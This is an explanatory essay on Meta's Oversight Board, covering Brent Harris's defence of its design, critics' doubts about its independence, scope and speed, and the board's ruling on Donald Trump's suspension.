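# Brent Harris's defence of Meta's Oversight Board and his critics' replies

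## How the board was designed, and whether it could be independent

The Oversight Board is an outside panel that reviews, and can overrule, Meta's decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, which owns all three, was itself called Facebook until October 2021. Brent Harris led the company team that designed the board, and he defended the design in company posts, press calls and interviews. The main dispute over his defence is whether a body can be independent of the company that created it, wrote its rules and pays for it.

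### Background

Facebook's Community Standards, its rules on what users may post, cover subjects such as hate speech, harassment and incitement to violence. By 2019 the company was applying them to more than two billion people. American law left it largely free to moderate posts as it chose, since the First Amendment limits what the government can do about speech, and statute protects platforms that moderate it.

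The law professor Kate Klonick, in *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020), followed the design from inside Harris's team, with no nondisclosure agreement and no company money. Klonick writes that the vast majority of users had no recourse after Facebook removed a post, and that those who got posts restored tended to know someone at the company or in the press. In September 2016 Facebook took down "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, after the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted it. Facebook had removed the picture thousands of times before, but this time a Norwegian newspaper put the removal on its front page, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, soon conceded that Facebook did not always get it right. Foreign interference in the 2016 American election, the leak of user data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica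 and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar then led to legislative inquiries in several countries.

Facebook had tried once before to share its authority. *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (Klonick, 2021) recounts that the company let users vote on site policies in 2009, but only 0.32 per cent took part in the first referendum, and it dropped the scheme in 2012. The idea of a court came from Noah Feldman, a Harvard professor of constitutional law and a college friend of Sandberg's. In a January 2018 memo, he proposed that social media companies set up "quasi-legal systems" for hard questions of free speech. Sandberg passed the memo to Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive. When Feldman presented the plan to Facebook's directors that November, some doubted it would do enough for the company's legitimacy and others feared rulings against its business interests.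 Zuckerberg, who could decide without them, defended the plan and soon ordered work to begin.

Harris had joined Facebook in January 2018. He held three degrees from Stanford, including one in law, and had worked as a consultant to nonprofits. His core team of about a dozen included people from the United Nations, the Obama White House and the Justice Department. He reported to Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, who reported to Zuckerberg. By August 2022, he was vice president of governance with a staff of 50, according to Concordia's short profile *Brent Harris* (2022). By October 2023, he had left that post to work on augmented reality. He was due to speak that month on a panel about the board, according to the panel's programme, Media Law Resource Center's *Online Content Moderation* (2023).

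### From appeal to ruling

The board's procedure comes from its charter of September 2019, which fixes the board's powers, and from more detailed bylaws that Facebook proposed in January 2020. A user whose post Facebook has removed must first exhaust the company's own appeals. The user then enters a case number on the board's website and explains in writing why the decision was wrong and why it matters to other people. The board's staff sort the submissions, and a committee of five members chooses cases by majority vote.

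Each case goes to a panel of five. Four are drawn at random from the whole board and the fifth at random from the members for the region the post mainly affects. The panelists' names stay secret. The panel works from the user's statement, Facebook's history of the case, the company's policy rationale and any outside research it wants; there is no oral hearing. A majority is enough for a decision, which must give reasons and may include dissents. The draft then goes to the full board, which publishes it if a majority approves. Otherwise, a new panel reviews the case.

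Facebook must carry out the board's ruling unless doing so would break the law. It can also refer cases to the board, which may decline them except in urgent cases, when the company can demand an expedited review. The bylaws set time limits for these steps and at first prevented users from appealing decisions about many kinds of content.

A ruling binds Facebook only on the post in question. Facebook promised to analyse whether it could feasibly treat identical posts in a parallel context the same way. The board may also make a policy recommendation, which the company must consider and answer in public but may refuse. A ruling can therefore restore one person's post while the rule that led to its removal stays in force for everyone else.

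### Harris's argument

Harris made his case in pieces, in the posts that accompanied the charter and bylaws, in an interview and in a press call. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A private company should not hold full responsibility for decisions about the speech of billions of people.
2. An institution that a company designs after wide outside consultation is stronger than one it launches alone.
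3. A separate trust, a separate staff and a careful selection of members make such an institution independent.
4. Facebook should therefore hand the last word on hard cases to a board of this kind, and the public has reason to trust the result.

The first premise comes from *Brent Harris on Facebook's Approach to Content Oversight* (Farrar and Harris, 2019), an interview for the London think tank Chatham House. Harris said of Facebook, "We shouldn't hold the full responsibility for content decisions," and gave this as the reason for both the board and the company's calls for government regulation. The premise is hard to dispute, but it does little to support this particular board, because it is an equally good reason for Facebook to give up some authority to a regulator or to a body shared by the whole industry.

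To support the second premise, Harris told Chatham House that in six months Facebook had talked to over 650 people from 88 countries in workshops and roundtables and had received more than 1,200 public submissions. The main workshops took place in Singapore, Delhi, Nairobi, Mexico City, New York and Berlin. At each, forty to fifty guests spent two days in mock panels, discussing two invented cases with the Community Standards as their guide. One case concerned a smiling girl's yearbook photo with the words "Kill All Men" in a thought bubble. Sixty per cent in New York voted to restore it, but only forty per cent in Nairobi did, which suggests that a global board could draw on little agreement.

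The consultation changed the design. A separate trust or endowment was the most common suggestion for keeping the board financially independent, and Facebook set up a trust. The rule that every panel include someone from the region concerned was nearly dropped at an internal meeting in June 2019, but it was back by August because, a team member told Klonick, people outside the company kept asking for it. Facebook did not follow the feedback on the largest question, how much power the board should have. Zoe Darmé, who ran the consultation, said of the outcome: "It's not what people told us they wanted." They had wanted the board to have real power over the company, she told Klonick, while some employees worried aloud that it might abolish the newsfeed. The second premise therefore holds in a modest form, since outsiders improved the plan within limits that Facebook set.

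The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Harris answers the demand for independence chiefly with the trust, which would hold Facebook's money, pay the members and formally appoint them. On the press call of 28 January 2020, transcribed in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), he added that the staff would answer to the board's members and not to Facebook. He introduced the staff's first director, Thomas Hughes, who came from the free-expression group Article 19 and had signed an open letter criticising Facebook's handling of content in 2018.

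Harris's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019) lists six steps for selecting members: sourcing, vetting, interviews, a diversity review, selection and orientation. Names came from the consultation, search firms and a public portal. The law firm Jenner & Block screened for conflicts of interest, ruling out current and former Facebook employees, their spouses, serving government officials, lobbyists for governments, senior party figures and large shareholders. Interviews followed a written guide, and the diversity review considered region, gender, politics, religion and profession. Facebook then made offers to a few co-chairs, who would help it choose the rest. According to the news story *Facebook delays naming oversight board members until 2020*, Harris told reporters that the candidates ranged from former heads of state to local judges and Facebook group moderators.

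### Who controlled the rules

Facebook wrote the charter, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, influenced the wording. During one meeting, Klonick noticed that "users" had become "people" throughout the draft and asked why. Harris exchanged glances with a colleague and said the feedback came from "people very high in the company". The team later explained that it came from Zuckerberg, who was trying to make the text more approachable. The edit may be harmless, but it shows that the person whose decisions the board would review was also revising its founding document.

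The company also drafted the first bylaws, before the board had any members. Harris himself raised the obvious objection to this on the January call. He answered that the bylaws described a working relationship between Facebook and the board and had to reflect the lessons of the consultation, and that it would have been unfair to make members spend their first weeks and months writing rules. This is a reasonable defence of a first draft, provided the members could change it afterwards. Harris had written in September 2019 that "ultimately the board alone" would be able to change the bylaws, and on the call he said it could amend them "without input from Facebook".

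Harris's assurance was true of only part of the document. Klonick reports that a two-thirds majority of the board could amend the provisions on its own members, administration and transparency reports. Every other change needed Facebook's approval, including any widening of the kinds of case that users could bring. That question mattered most to the board's reach, and on it Harris was wrong. Notes added to Harris's *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board* (2020) record three sets of amendments to the bylaws by February 2022, and the Oversight Board (2025) has published a version dated June 2025.

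Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), amendments need the approval of the company, a majority of the board and a majority of the individual trustees. Facebook can therefore block any increase in the board's powers, but it cannot take them away by itself. It can influence the board more simply, because the board judges cases by the Community Standards and the company's stated values, and Facebook can rewrite both at will.

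### Who chose the members

Facebook probably had to play some role in choosing the first members. A selection committee would have raised the same problem, since someone would have had to choose it, and the team thought a worldwide vote unworkable. As a compromise, the charter had Facebook choose the co-chairs and then fill the other seats jointly with them, after which a committee of the board would take over. Just Security's *Evaluating Facebook's New Oversight Board for Content Moderation*, a review of the charter on a law and policy site, accepted this as a way for the board to grow more independent over time. But the charter set no date for the handover. The team had first expected Facebook to step back once it had announced eleven to fifteen members. By March 2020 the planned number was in the twenties, and staff were telling Klonick that the company might stay involved after the announcement.

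The first twenty members included Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, and the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman. Some Facebook employees were angry about Michael McConnell, a retired judge who had once argued in the Supreme Court that the Boy Scouts should be free to exclude gay people. Harris replied that most of the world is far more conservative than Menlo Park, where Facebook has its headquarters. Donald Trump telephoned Zuckerberg to complain about the membership, but Facebook did not change it.

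Once appointed, members have real protection. The trustees may remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their rulings, and the board's pay may not depend on how it decides. Just Security's review called the removal rule critical because it shields members from retaliation. But members serve up to three three-year terms, and the charter does not forbid the trustees, who oversee renewals, from considering a member's rulings at renewal.

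Jameel Jaffer, who directs the Knight First Amendment Institute, had a different worry. He declined to be considered for a seat and told Klonick that Facebook might use membership "as a way of co-opting advocates and academics" who would otherwise criticise it more. Rules on removal don't address this, since co-option works through salary, access and collegial feeling, without any threat. Members were paid six figures for about fifteen hours a week. Thorning-Schmidt, who had known Clegg since their student days, told the New Statesman that she, too, had at first feared the board was a marketing exercise. She joined after Zuckerberg promised her that Facebook would follow the board's decisions.

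The board's first months give some support to Jaffer's fear and some reason to doubt it. Facebook assigned the new members reading, some of which one member dismissed as "P.R. crap", and its employees sat in on early meetings and mock deliberations. Members complained that the people they were meant to oversee were teaching them how to do it. The invitations to Facebook staff then stopped.

A director of policy at Facebook joked to colleagues about how many decisions the company would have to let the board "win to make it legit". The joke doesn't prove that there was a plan, but it shows why a count of overturned decisions can't establish by itself that the board is independent. An independent board would rule against Facebook fairly often, and so would a tame one that the company wanted to look independent. It also matters how much those rulings hurt the company.

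### Who held the money

In December 2019 Facebook committed $130 million to the trust, enough for about six years, or two terms. The money was to cover staff, offices and travel, according to Engadget's *Facebook pledges $130 million for its content oversight board* (2019). Heather Moore, Harris's colleague, stressed on the January call that the company could not take the grant back. The grant was a compromise between two options the team had considered. Yearly payments would have let Facebook review the board's value annually, while a permanent endowment would have ended the board's dependence on Facebook but left money tied up if the board failed.

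Critics focused on the trust rather than the grant. Facebook appoints all the individual trustees, who earn $200,000 a year, and the board has no say in their removal. The trustees approve the board's budget, based partly on whether it fits the board's "stated purpose". Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board* concludes from this that the company kept financial control. Klonick found "meaningful financial independence" in the same arrangement, citing the irrevocable grant, the rules against self-dealing and the trustees' duty to protect the members' judgment.

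Klonick has the stronger argument for the first six years. Facebook could not cancel the money in response to a ruling it disliked, and trustees who underfunded the board would have been in breach of their stated task. The critics' argument gets stronger as the grant runs down, because a board that will need a new grant has a reason to consider how its donor will react. Facebook said it planned to keep paying, and Moore spoke of opening talks about an endowment after two or three years, but neither was a commitment.

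### Two senses of legitimacy

Both sides said the board needed legitimacy, but they did not always mean the same thing by it. Legitimacy can mean that people accept a body's right to decide for them, or that the body's independence and procedures justify that right, whether or not people accept it.

Facebook's side cared most about acceptance. Zuckerberg told Klonick that "a structure that people can trust" could create legitimacy over the long term. Harris later compared the board to Tinkerbell, the fairy in *Peter Pan* who depends on belief, saying "you just have to have enough people that believe". The trust, staff and selection process he cites belong to the second sense, but he uses them to support the first, as reasons for people to believe in the board. The board now makes a similar appeal to its structure in *How We Are Governed*.

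Just Security's reviewers treated legitimacy as a matter of justification, which depended on the board's insulation from Facebook, the quality of its decisions and the company's response to them. Jaffer's objection connects justification with acceptance. If Facebook wins acceptance by recruiting its likely critics, their silence is no longer evidence that the board deserves it. Sarah T. Roberts, a professor of information studies at UCLA who attended the New York workshop, addressed only acceptance. She told Klonick that the project "seemed destined for failure" because sceptics would think Facebook had captured the board and others would call it a pseudo-institution that did too little.

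In a 2019 paper that the Media Law Resource Center included in its panel reading, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that the board could help people accept rules they disagree with by reasoning publicly about disputed posts. That made the board's published decisions more important than its founding documents, and it could not write any decisions until it had cases.

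## The opening in October 2020, and the complaint that the board was slow and narrow

The board opened for cases on 22 October 2020. Harris announced the opening in *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases*, telling people on Facebook and Instagram that they could now appeal the removal of their own posts. Klonick reports that Facebook began with a random five per cent of users and extended the right to the rest over the next month. Critics complained that the board had arrived late, would work slowly and could hear too little to matter.

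### The missed dates

The delay is easy to measure because Facebook had published a schedule. In September 2019 Harris said the goal was to name the first members by the end of that year. Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019) gave the target as eleven members, the minimum the board needed to operate. Harris's post on the charter also set dates for the first cases and for user appeals.

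| Step | Facebook's target | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| First members named | End of 2019 | May 2020 |
| User appeals open | First half of 2020 | 22 October 2020 |
| First cases before the board | Early 2020 | 1 December 2020 |
| First rulings | None given | 28 January 2021 |

In December 2019 Harris admitted the first delay. Harris (2019) wrote in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that Facebook had decided to take more time over the candidates who kept coming forward, and he told reporters that the trust had also proved more complicated than expected. A spokesman for the board later also blamed the coronavirus, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2020). The pandemic did force Facebook to cancel in-person training for members, but it can't explain the deadline missed in 2019. In June 2020 the campaign group Accountable Tech published a dated list of the delays,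 *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020). The group predicted that the board would not be operational "anytime soon", but it opened four months later.

The day before the opening, Harris answered the charge of slowness in an interview for Platformer's *Facebook's Supreme Court arrives*. "From January 1, we have been in institution-building mode," he said. He doubted that many institutions had got ready in ten months to take appeals from two billion people, and thought Facebook had "moved pretty fast". The comparison with other institutions is reasonable, although his ten months leave out more than a year of design work. Even two years is not long to build a tribunal with worldwide reach. But Facebook had chosen the dates, and Harris's answer doesn't explain why it promised a working board in early 2020 before it had chosen any members.

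### How long a case could take

Under the first bylaws, a user had 15 days after Facebook's final decision to appeal to the board. The board then had to choose and decide the case, and Facebook had seven days to carry out the ruling, all within 90 days of Facebook's final decision. Douek (2020) points out in *Facebook's Oversight Board Bylaws* that the 90 days also had to cover any review by a second panel. If the user took all 15 days and Facebook took all seven, the board had 68 days left.

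When the board added a policy recommendation, Facebook had 30 days to answer it in public. This partly met an earlier objection from the Open Technology Institute at the think tank New America, which had complained in *Facebook’s Final Charter for Its Content Oversight Board Takes Encouraging Steps* (2019) that the charter did not oblige Facebook to explain why it rejected the board's advice.

On Facebook's press call of January 2020, two journalists challenged the time limits, and Harris's colleagues answered them. Casey Newton, then of the technology site The Verge, said seven days felt like a long time to leave up a post that the board had judged harmful. Fay Johnson, the product manager, replied that Facebook would act as fast as it could, especially where there was a risk of real-world harm. She said it needed the rest of the week to notify users, find copies of the post and load the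 image or video into the systems that detect matches. Her answer justifies taking a week to remove the copies, but she gave no firm deadline for removing the original, which Newton had asked about.

Danielle Abril of Fortune said Facebook's feeds move so quickly that a post would be irrelevant by the time the board restored or removed it. Heather Moore replied that 90 days was a maximum, that the board might need outside research, and that it should get faster with practice. Johnson added that translation and the user's statement took time, and that rulings would affect future cases. Neither disputed that the post itself would be irrelevant by then. Klonick notes that 1.8 million people saw the conspiracy video "Plandemic" before Facebook took it down, within a few days of its going viral in May 2020. A panel that took weeks to rule could not have limited the video's spread.

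Douek wrote that the ninety-day limit was a very long time on the internet, but might be too short for questions that have troubled constitutional courts for centuries. She thought the quality of the board's reasoning mattered more to its legitimacy than its speed. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, one of the co-chairs, similarly told reporters at the launch that the board wanted quality and did not want to work under great time pressure. This is a good defence of slow rulings on policy, but it is little help to a user whose post was about last week's news.

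The board soon loosened the limit. Douek and Sewell (2022), in *Meta’s Oversight Board Often Turns in Its Homework Late. Does it Matter?*, record that it moved the starting point in March 2021 to the day it assigned a case to a panel, and in November 2021 to the day it announced the case. After that, a user could wait well over 90 days from Facebook's final decision without anyone missing a deadline.

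Expedited review, which only Facebook could demand, had a shorter limit of 30 days. Harris had explained in January that outside advisers wanted some cases heard much more quickly, and that the procedure would let the board weigh in on the company's most significant decisions. Douek suggested that an obvious use would be to review political posts in the days before an election.

On opening day, twelve days before the American presidential election, Harris told reporters that Facebook would not send the board any case for expedited review before the vote on 3 November. Expedited review was the procedure most likely to produce a ruling in time. There was a case for caution, since the members had never decided a real dispute and a 30-day review begun that day could have run until 21 November. But the decision left the board with no practical part in the election, which had made many people impatient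 for it to open. In September Jamal Greene, another co-chair, had said it was "conceivable" that Facebook would send election cases, according to a CNN report in KVIA's *Facebook’s oversight board will start reviewing controversial content before the election* (2020). That same month a group of Facebook's critics, including organisers of an advertising boycott, had set up a group called the Real Facebook Oversight Board to comment on the company's decisions without waiting.

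### What users could appeal

At first users could appeal only when Facebook had removed their own content, not when they thought it had wrongly left up someone else's. In his launch post, Harris blamed this on how the company's moderation systems worked, and added that content left up was "very much in scope from Day 1" because Facebook could refer it. That was true, but it meant that the company under review decided which of the posts it had left up the board could consider.

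Douek objected that this "stacks the deck". She compared it to a tennis match in which players can use video review to challenge balls called out but not balls called in. Many of Facebook's worst controversies had come from posts it left up, including hate speech in Myanmar and a video of Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, edited to make her look drunk. A board that hears only from people whose posts Facebook removed will also hear mostly arguments for leaving more up. Klonick feared the board could become a forum for "trolls and extremists who are angry about ...".

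The restriction would have prevented users from appealing Facebook's earlier decision to leave up a post by Donald Trump. During the Black Lives Matter protests, when the board was three weeks old, Trump threatened to send in the military and wrote "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Many Facebook employees were angry that the company left the post up. The board was not yet taking cases, but its members argued for two hours over whether to say something anyway, and decided against it.

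Johnson gave reporters three reasons for starting with removals: the existing systems already handled them, wrongful removals did the most damage to free expression, and an appeal against someone else's post was more complicated because the person who wrote it needed a chance to respond. Appeals against other people's posts were in fact harder to handle. Many people may report one post, and when such appeals began, the board had to gather them into a single case file. Avoiding controversy was also a motive for caution. Nick Clegg, Harris's superior, told Klonick in 2019 that he was reluctant to give the board sensitive topics early on and would love "a relatively uncontroversial period of time".

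Users also could not appeal decisions about political advertising, the suspension of accounts and groups, or the algorithms that decide which posts people see. Here too the board depended on referrals from Facebook. Clegg ruled out any review of whether to fact-check political advertisements until after the 2020 election, and the bylaws excluded WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's private messages, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The omission of algorithms worried Douek most, because Facebook could avoid the board's review by pushing a difficult post so far down people's feeds that few would see it. The user would have nothing to appeal, since Facebook had not removed the post.

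The bylaws promised a wider remit "in the future" but gave no date. At the launch Thomas Hughes, the board's staff director, said that from early 2021 it aimed to take appeals about content Facebook had left up, while Facebook told Klonick it would be ready by the middle of that year. The change came on 13 April 2021, according to Associated Press' *Facebook users can appeal harmful content to oversight board* (2021). Users could then ask for the removal of other people's posts, photos, videos, comments and shares, as the Oversight Board explained, although the option took some weeks to reach everyone. Facebook had therefore done what it said it would do about Douek's main complaint within six months of the opening. The extension did not cover advertising or algorithms.

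### Six cases from 20,000

The Oversight Board (2020) announced its first six cases on 1 December. It had chosen them from more than 20,000 submissions, a selection rate of about 0.03 per cent. Facebook estimated that up to 200,000 posts became eligible for appeal every day. Greene had spoken of hearing roughly 100 cases a year, which would be one for every 730,000 eligible posts at Facebook's upper estimate.

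Even 100 cases a year would have been hard to reach. On the launch call Thorning-Schmidt said the board would hear "very few" cases, and Axios' *Facebook Oversight Board begins hearing appeals* reported that about three panels would sit at a time. Three panels, each spending 90 days on one case, would finish about a dozen cases a year, so Greene's figure required much quicker rulings or panels that handled several cases at once.

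Five of the six cases came from users and one from Facebook, and all six concerned removals. The board soon dropped one, about a comment quoting the former Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, because another user had deleted the post it was attached to. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* (2021) describes the replacement, a picture of a man with a sheathed sword and a text about the French president. Facebook had referred that case too, and it also concerned a removal. Harris had said the company's referrals would include content left up, and the board may have received some and not selected them. Either way, the first cases did nothing to ease Douek's worry.

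On 28 January 2021 the Oversight Board (2021) published five rulings and nine policy recommendations. It upheld the removal of a post that used a slur against Azerbaijanis and overturned the other four removals, including those of a Brazilian picture showing the symptoms of breast cancer and a French post promoting hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19. In *Facebook’s Oversight Board finds that the social network isn’t great at making tough decisions*, Abril (2021) took the result as a sign that Facebook often fails to enforce its rules properly. Five cases picked for their difficulty can't show how often it fails, because four reversals would be unsurprising even if Facebook decided nearly all its ordinary cases correctly.

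Harris had already responded to this complaint in January 2020, a year before there were any figures on the share of appeals the board hears. He wrote that he expected the board to choose cases with the "greatest potential to guide Facebook's future decisions and policies". Newton, writing in Platformer, drew on an old controversy to give an example in which a ruling on one breastfeeding photograph might lead Facebook to relax its policy for everyone. If the board works this way, the share of appeals it hears is the wrong measure, as it would be for a supreme court.

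The reply depends on Facebook applying each ruling beyond the post in question, which the company had promised only to consider. Greene said on the launch call that the board expected its decisions to bind Facebook on similar content, but the bylaws did not require this. Choosing cases for their wider effect also does not help the thousands of people whose appeals the board turns away. Douek (2019), in *Facebook’s “Oversight Board”*, had already argued that the board would hear too few cases to meet demands for due process in individual decisions. Harris never showed otherwise, and he practically concedes the point in his account of how the board should choose its cases.

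### Harris's case for gradual progress

On the January press call, a German reporter, Max Hoppenstedt, asked whether Facebook would have referred something like the Pelosi video to the board. Harris said the company would send some of the hardest questions of the day, but that the board first needed a chance to "walk". He said the work for the next year would mostly be setting up the institution. That order was sensible, but Harris gave no dates, so critics could not tell whether the board was slow because it was still new or because Facebook preferred it that way.

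Harris made the argument more generally in Radiolab's *Facebook's Supreme Court* (2021). He had worked on climate for about 15 years before he joined Facebook, and he called the two problems "deeply analogous". He said that people cause both, that both need major regulation as well as effort from industry, and that the solutions to both will come in increments. He said the Paris climate agreement is not enough but is much better than what came before, and he said much the same of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He worried that critics would "kill off incremental good progress" because it did not solve everything.

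Harris is right that the board should not be rejected merely because it is incomplete. A user who wins an appeal is better off than one who had nowhere to appeal, and the extension of April 2021 shows that the board's remit can widen. His analogy with the Paris agreement and the Montreal Protocol is weaker on who sets the limits, because governments negotiated those treaties, whereas Facebook wrote the board's first rules and could veto any widening of its remit. A closer parallel would be a panel set up by an oil company to review some of its own emissions.

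Partial progress can also do harm if it replaces something better. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, told Klonick that the board was "a gigantic waste of time and money", and she believed it would help Facebook avoid regulation. Harris assumed that the board would be one step among many and that regulation would still come. Neither offered evidence for their prediction, and little was available in early 2021.

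Harris told Radiolab that if the board worked and people came to believe in it, Facebook might add regional tribunals beneath it. These could hear far more cases and might give individual users some of the due process that Douek found missing, but Harris set no date for them.

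## The Trump suspension, and the charge that Facebook was passing on responsibility

When Radiolab broadcast its interview with Harris in February 2021, the board was already considering whether Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump. Harris had argued that a private company should not hold full responsibility for such decisions. But Facebook had suspended a sitting president on its own authority and had not sought an outside opinion until two weeks later. Critics thought the company wanted someone else to take the blame.

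### From the suspension to the referral

On 6 January 2021, Trump supporters broke into the Capitol in Washington while Congress was counting the electoral votes, and five people died. The Oversight Board's May 2021 ruling, *Former President Trump's suspension*, describes what happened on Facebook that day. At 16:21 Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home, but also repeated his false claim of a stolen election and said, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it after 80 minutes. At 18:07 he posted a written statement about "great patriots" that ended "Remember this day forever!", which Facebook removed after eight minutes. The company blocked him from posting for 24 hours, and on 7 January extended the block "indefinitely and for at least the next two weeks".

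Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told Klonick that the suspension might be a public service, but that it was "a remarkable power for any entity, public or private, to have". Harris's defence of the board starts from much the same worry. Trump could appeal the removal of his two posts, but only Facebook could refer his suspension to the board.

Members of Harris's governance team and of the board's trust urged Facebook's leaders to refer the case to the board, arguing that withholding it would undermine the board's legitimacy. Nick Clegg, who in 2019 had hoped for a quiet start for the board, now called the referral "a no-brainer" and said that without it Facebook would be "hobbling" the board from the beginning. Zuckerberg had been more cautious the previous summer, when he told Klonick that in the board's place he would be wary of an early case so charged that it polarised the members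 and the public.

Facebook referred the case on 21 January, the day after Joe Biden's inauguration. Board members learned of it half an hour before the public did. According to Meta's *Case on former President Trump’s suspension from Facebook*, the company referred the case because a decision of such significance called for "an independent judgment". Facebook asked whether it had been right to bar Trump indefinitely and invited advice on suspending political leaders in general. The case went through the board's standard procedure, although Facebook could have demanded an expedited review.

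### What the Tinkerbell comparison concedes

In Klonick's account of this debate, Harris compared the board to Tinkerbell. You can "build all the things", he said, but enough people have to believe in the board "in order to make it real". He was conceding that the charter, the trust and the selection of members could not by themselves give the board authority.

The concession is accurate. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes the board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". Its rulings "technically bind no one", according to the article, because no state enforces them. The board depends on Facebook keeping its promise to obey, and if Facebook broke that promise, the main consequence would be public anger. There would be little anger if few people took the board seriously.

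On this view, the governance team had a good argument for the referral, because few people would have believed in a board that never reviewed the most disputed decision Facebook had made. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg's Grand Illusion*, a commentary on Klonick's article, went further, arguing that norms might make the board powerful even if Facebook had created it for cynical reasons. Once people expect the company to send the board its hardest cases and follow the rulings, it becomes awkward to stop.

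But Harris was talking about acceptance, and people can believe in a body that does not deserve it. His comparison also leaves Facebook in control of the board's chances to win acceptance, since the company alone decided whether the board would get this case. Trump's suspension was so prominent that withholding it from the board would have been embarrassing. A suspended politician in a smaller country could not count on the same pressure to refer the case.

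### The ruling of 5 May

The board published its decision 104 days after the referral. It had received 9,666 public comments, all but 278 from the United States and Canada, and a statement on Trump's behalf. The statement argued that both posts had called for peace, and that Facebook had made up a rule about peaceful transfers of power after the events it used to justify the rule.

The board agreed with Facebook that Trump's posts broke its rules. He had praised people engaged in violence while it was going on, which the Community Standard on dangerous individuals and organisations forbade. A minority of members would also have found that he broke the rule against incitement, but the majority thought it unnecessary to decide that question.

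The board judged the penalty by a three-part test from international human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to rest on a clear and accessible rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to the risk of harm. To assess proportionality, it applied the six factors of the Rabat Plan of Action, a guide to identifying incitement that experts drew up with United Nations support. The factors are the context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the words, their reach, and how imminent the harm is. Trump was president and had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, and the riot was still under way. The board could not settle what he intended, but thought he probably knew, or should have known, that his words risked legitimising violence. It concluded that Facebook had been justified in restricting his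 accounts on 6 January and extending the restriction the next day.

The suspension's indefinite length did not meet the test's requirement for a clear rule. Facebook's published penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Its rules did not mention indefinite suspension, and the company gave the board no earlier examples and no criteria for ending one. The board objected that a power without limits could let Facebook silence harmless speech elsewhere in the world, or put off acting against dangerous speech.

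The board left the penalty to Facebook, though it could have chosen one itself. It gave the company six months to re-examine the case and set a penalty based on the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm, under clear and proportionate rules. It wrote that by imposing a "standardless penalty" and then referring the case, "Facebook seeks to avoid its responsibilities". A minority of the board wanted to attach conditions to any return, including that Facebook seek the withdrawal of Trump's praise for the rioters. The minority would also have weighed his earlier posts, including the one about looting and shooting that the board had decided not to comment on in 2020.

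The board also recommended that Facebook act quickly when any influential user posed an imminent danger, even if the user's posts were newsworthy, and reassess the risk before a suspension ran out. It asked the company to publish its rules on penalties and a policy for crises. It also asked Facebook to explain "cross-check", a system that gave some high-profile accounts an extra internal review before Facebook enforced its rules against them, and to report its error rate. The most ambitious recommendation was that Facebook investigate how its design and policies might have contributed to the election-fraud story and the violence.

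Facebook had already shown some reluctance on that subject. The board asked the company 46 questions, and it refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Among the unanswered questions were these:

- how the News Feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts
- whether Facebook had studied those design choices in relation to 6 January, or planned to
- whether politicians or their staff had contacted the company about the suspension
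- whether suspending an account affected advertisers' ability to target its followers

Facebook justified its refusals by saying variously that the board did not reasonably need the information, that providing it was not technically possible, or that legal privilege, privacy or safety concerns prevented disclosure. A restriction on speech is supposed to be the least intrusive one that works, and the board wrote that without answers about amplification it could hardly tell whether milder measures, taken earlier, would have been enough.

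### Facebook's answer and Trump's return

Clegg, not Harris, gave the company's public replies. In *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook’s Decision to Suspend Donald Trump’s Accounts*, published on the day of the ruling, Clegg (2021) wrote that the company was pleased the board had recognised the "unprecedented circumstances" and would now work out a clear and proportionate penalty. Vanity Fair reported that people who knew Zuckerberg expected him to use all the time available, but Facebook took only a month.

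In June, Clegg's *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years* (2021) announced a new scale of penalties for public figures who incite or celebrate violence during civil unrest. Suspensions ranged from one month to two years, and Trump received the maximum, counted from 7 January 2021. After two years, Facebook would consult experts on whether the risk to public safety had receded, and could extend the suspension if it had not. Further violations after his return would bring rapidly escalating penalties.

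Clegg called the board's decision "accountability in action" and said it confirmed the company's view that it should not make so many content decisions by itself. That view is also Harris's first premise, but the ruling is an odd confirmation of it, because the board had just told Facebook to make this decision itself.

Facebook (2021) counted 19 recommendations and promised to carry out 15 in full and one in part. It was still assessing two and rejected one, the request for error rates under cross-check, saying it had no system for measuring them. The total of 15 overstates how much Facebook agreed to change, because several of those recommendations describe things it said it already did, such as considering the context of a public figure's posts. But it did publish its system of strikes and drop its presumption that whatever politicians say is of public interest.

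Facebook also admitted that it had given the board a false answer about its newsworthiness allowance, which lets some rule-breaking posts stay up in the public interest. It had told the board that it had never applied the allowance to anything on Trump's accounts. While compiling data to answer the recommendations, it found that it had done so in August 2019, for a video of a rally at which Trump mocked a man's weight. The mistake did not affect the outcome, but the board had relied on Facebook for the information and could not check it.

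The one recommendation Facebook accepted in part was that it investigate itself. The company pointed to a research partnership with nearly 20 outside academics to study its effect on elections. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook says elected officials should investigate its role in January 6* quotes the company's position that responsibility lay "with the insurrectionists and those who encouraged them". The same article reports that an internal review obtained by BuzzFeed acknowledged that much of the incitement took place on Facebook.

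The Oversight Board said it was encouraged by the response and noted that Facebook had set a penalty within the time allowed. In January 2023, when the two years were up, Meta announced that it would let Trump return, and it restored his accounts in February.

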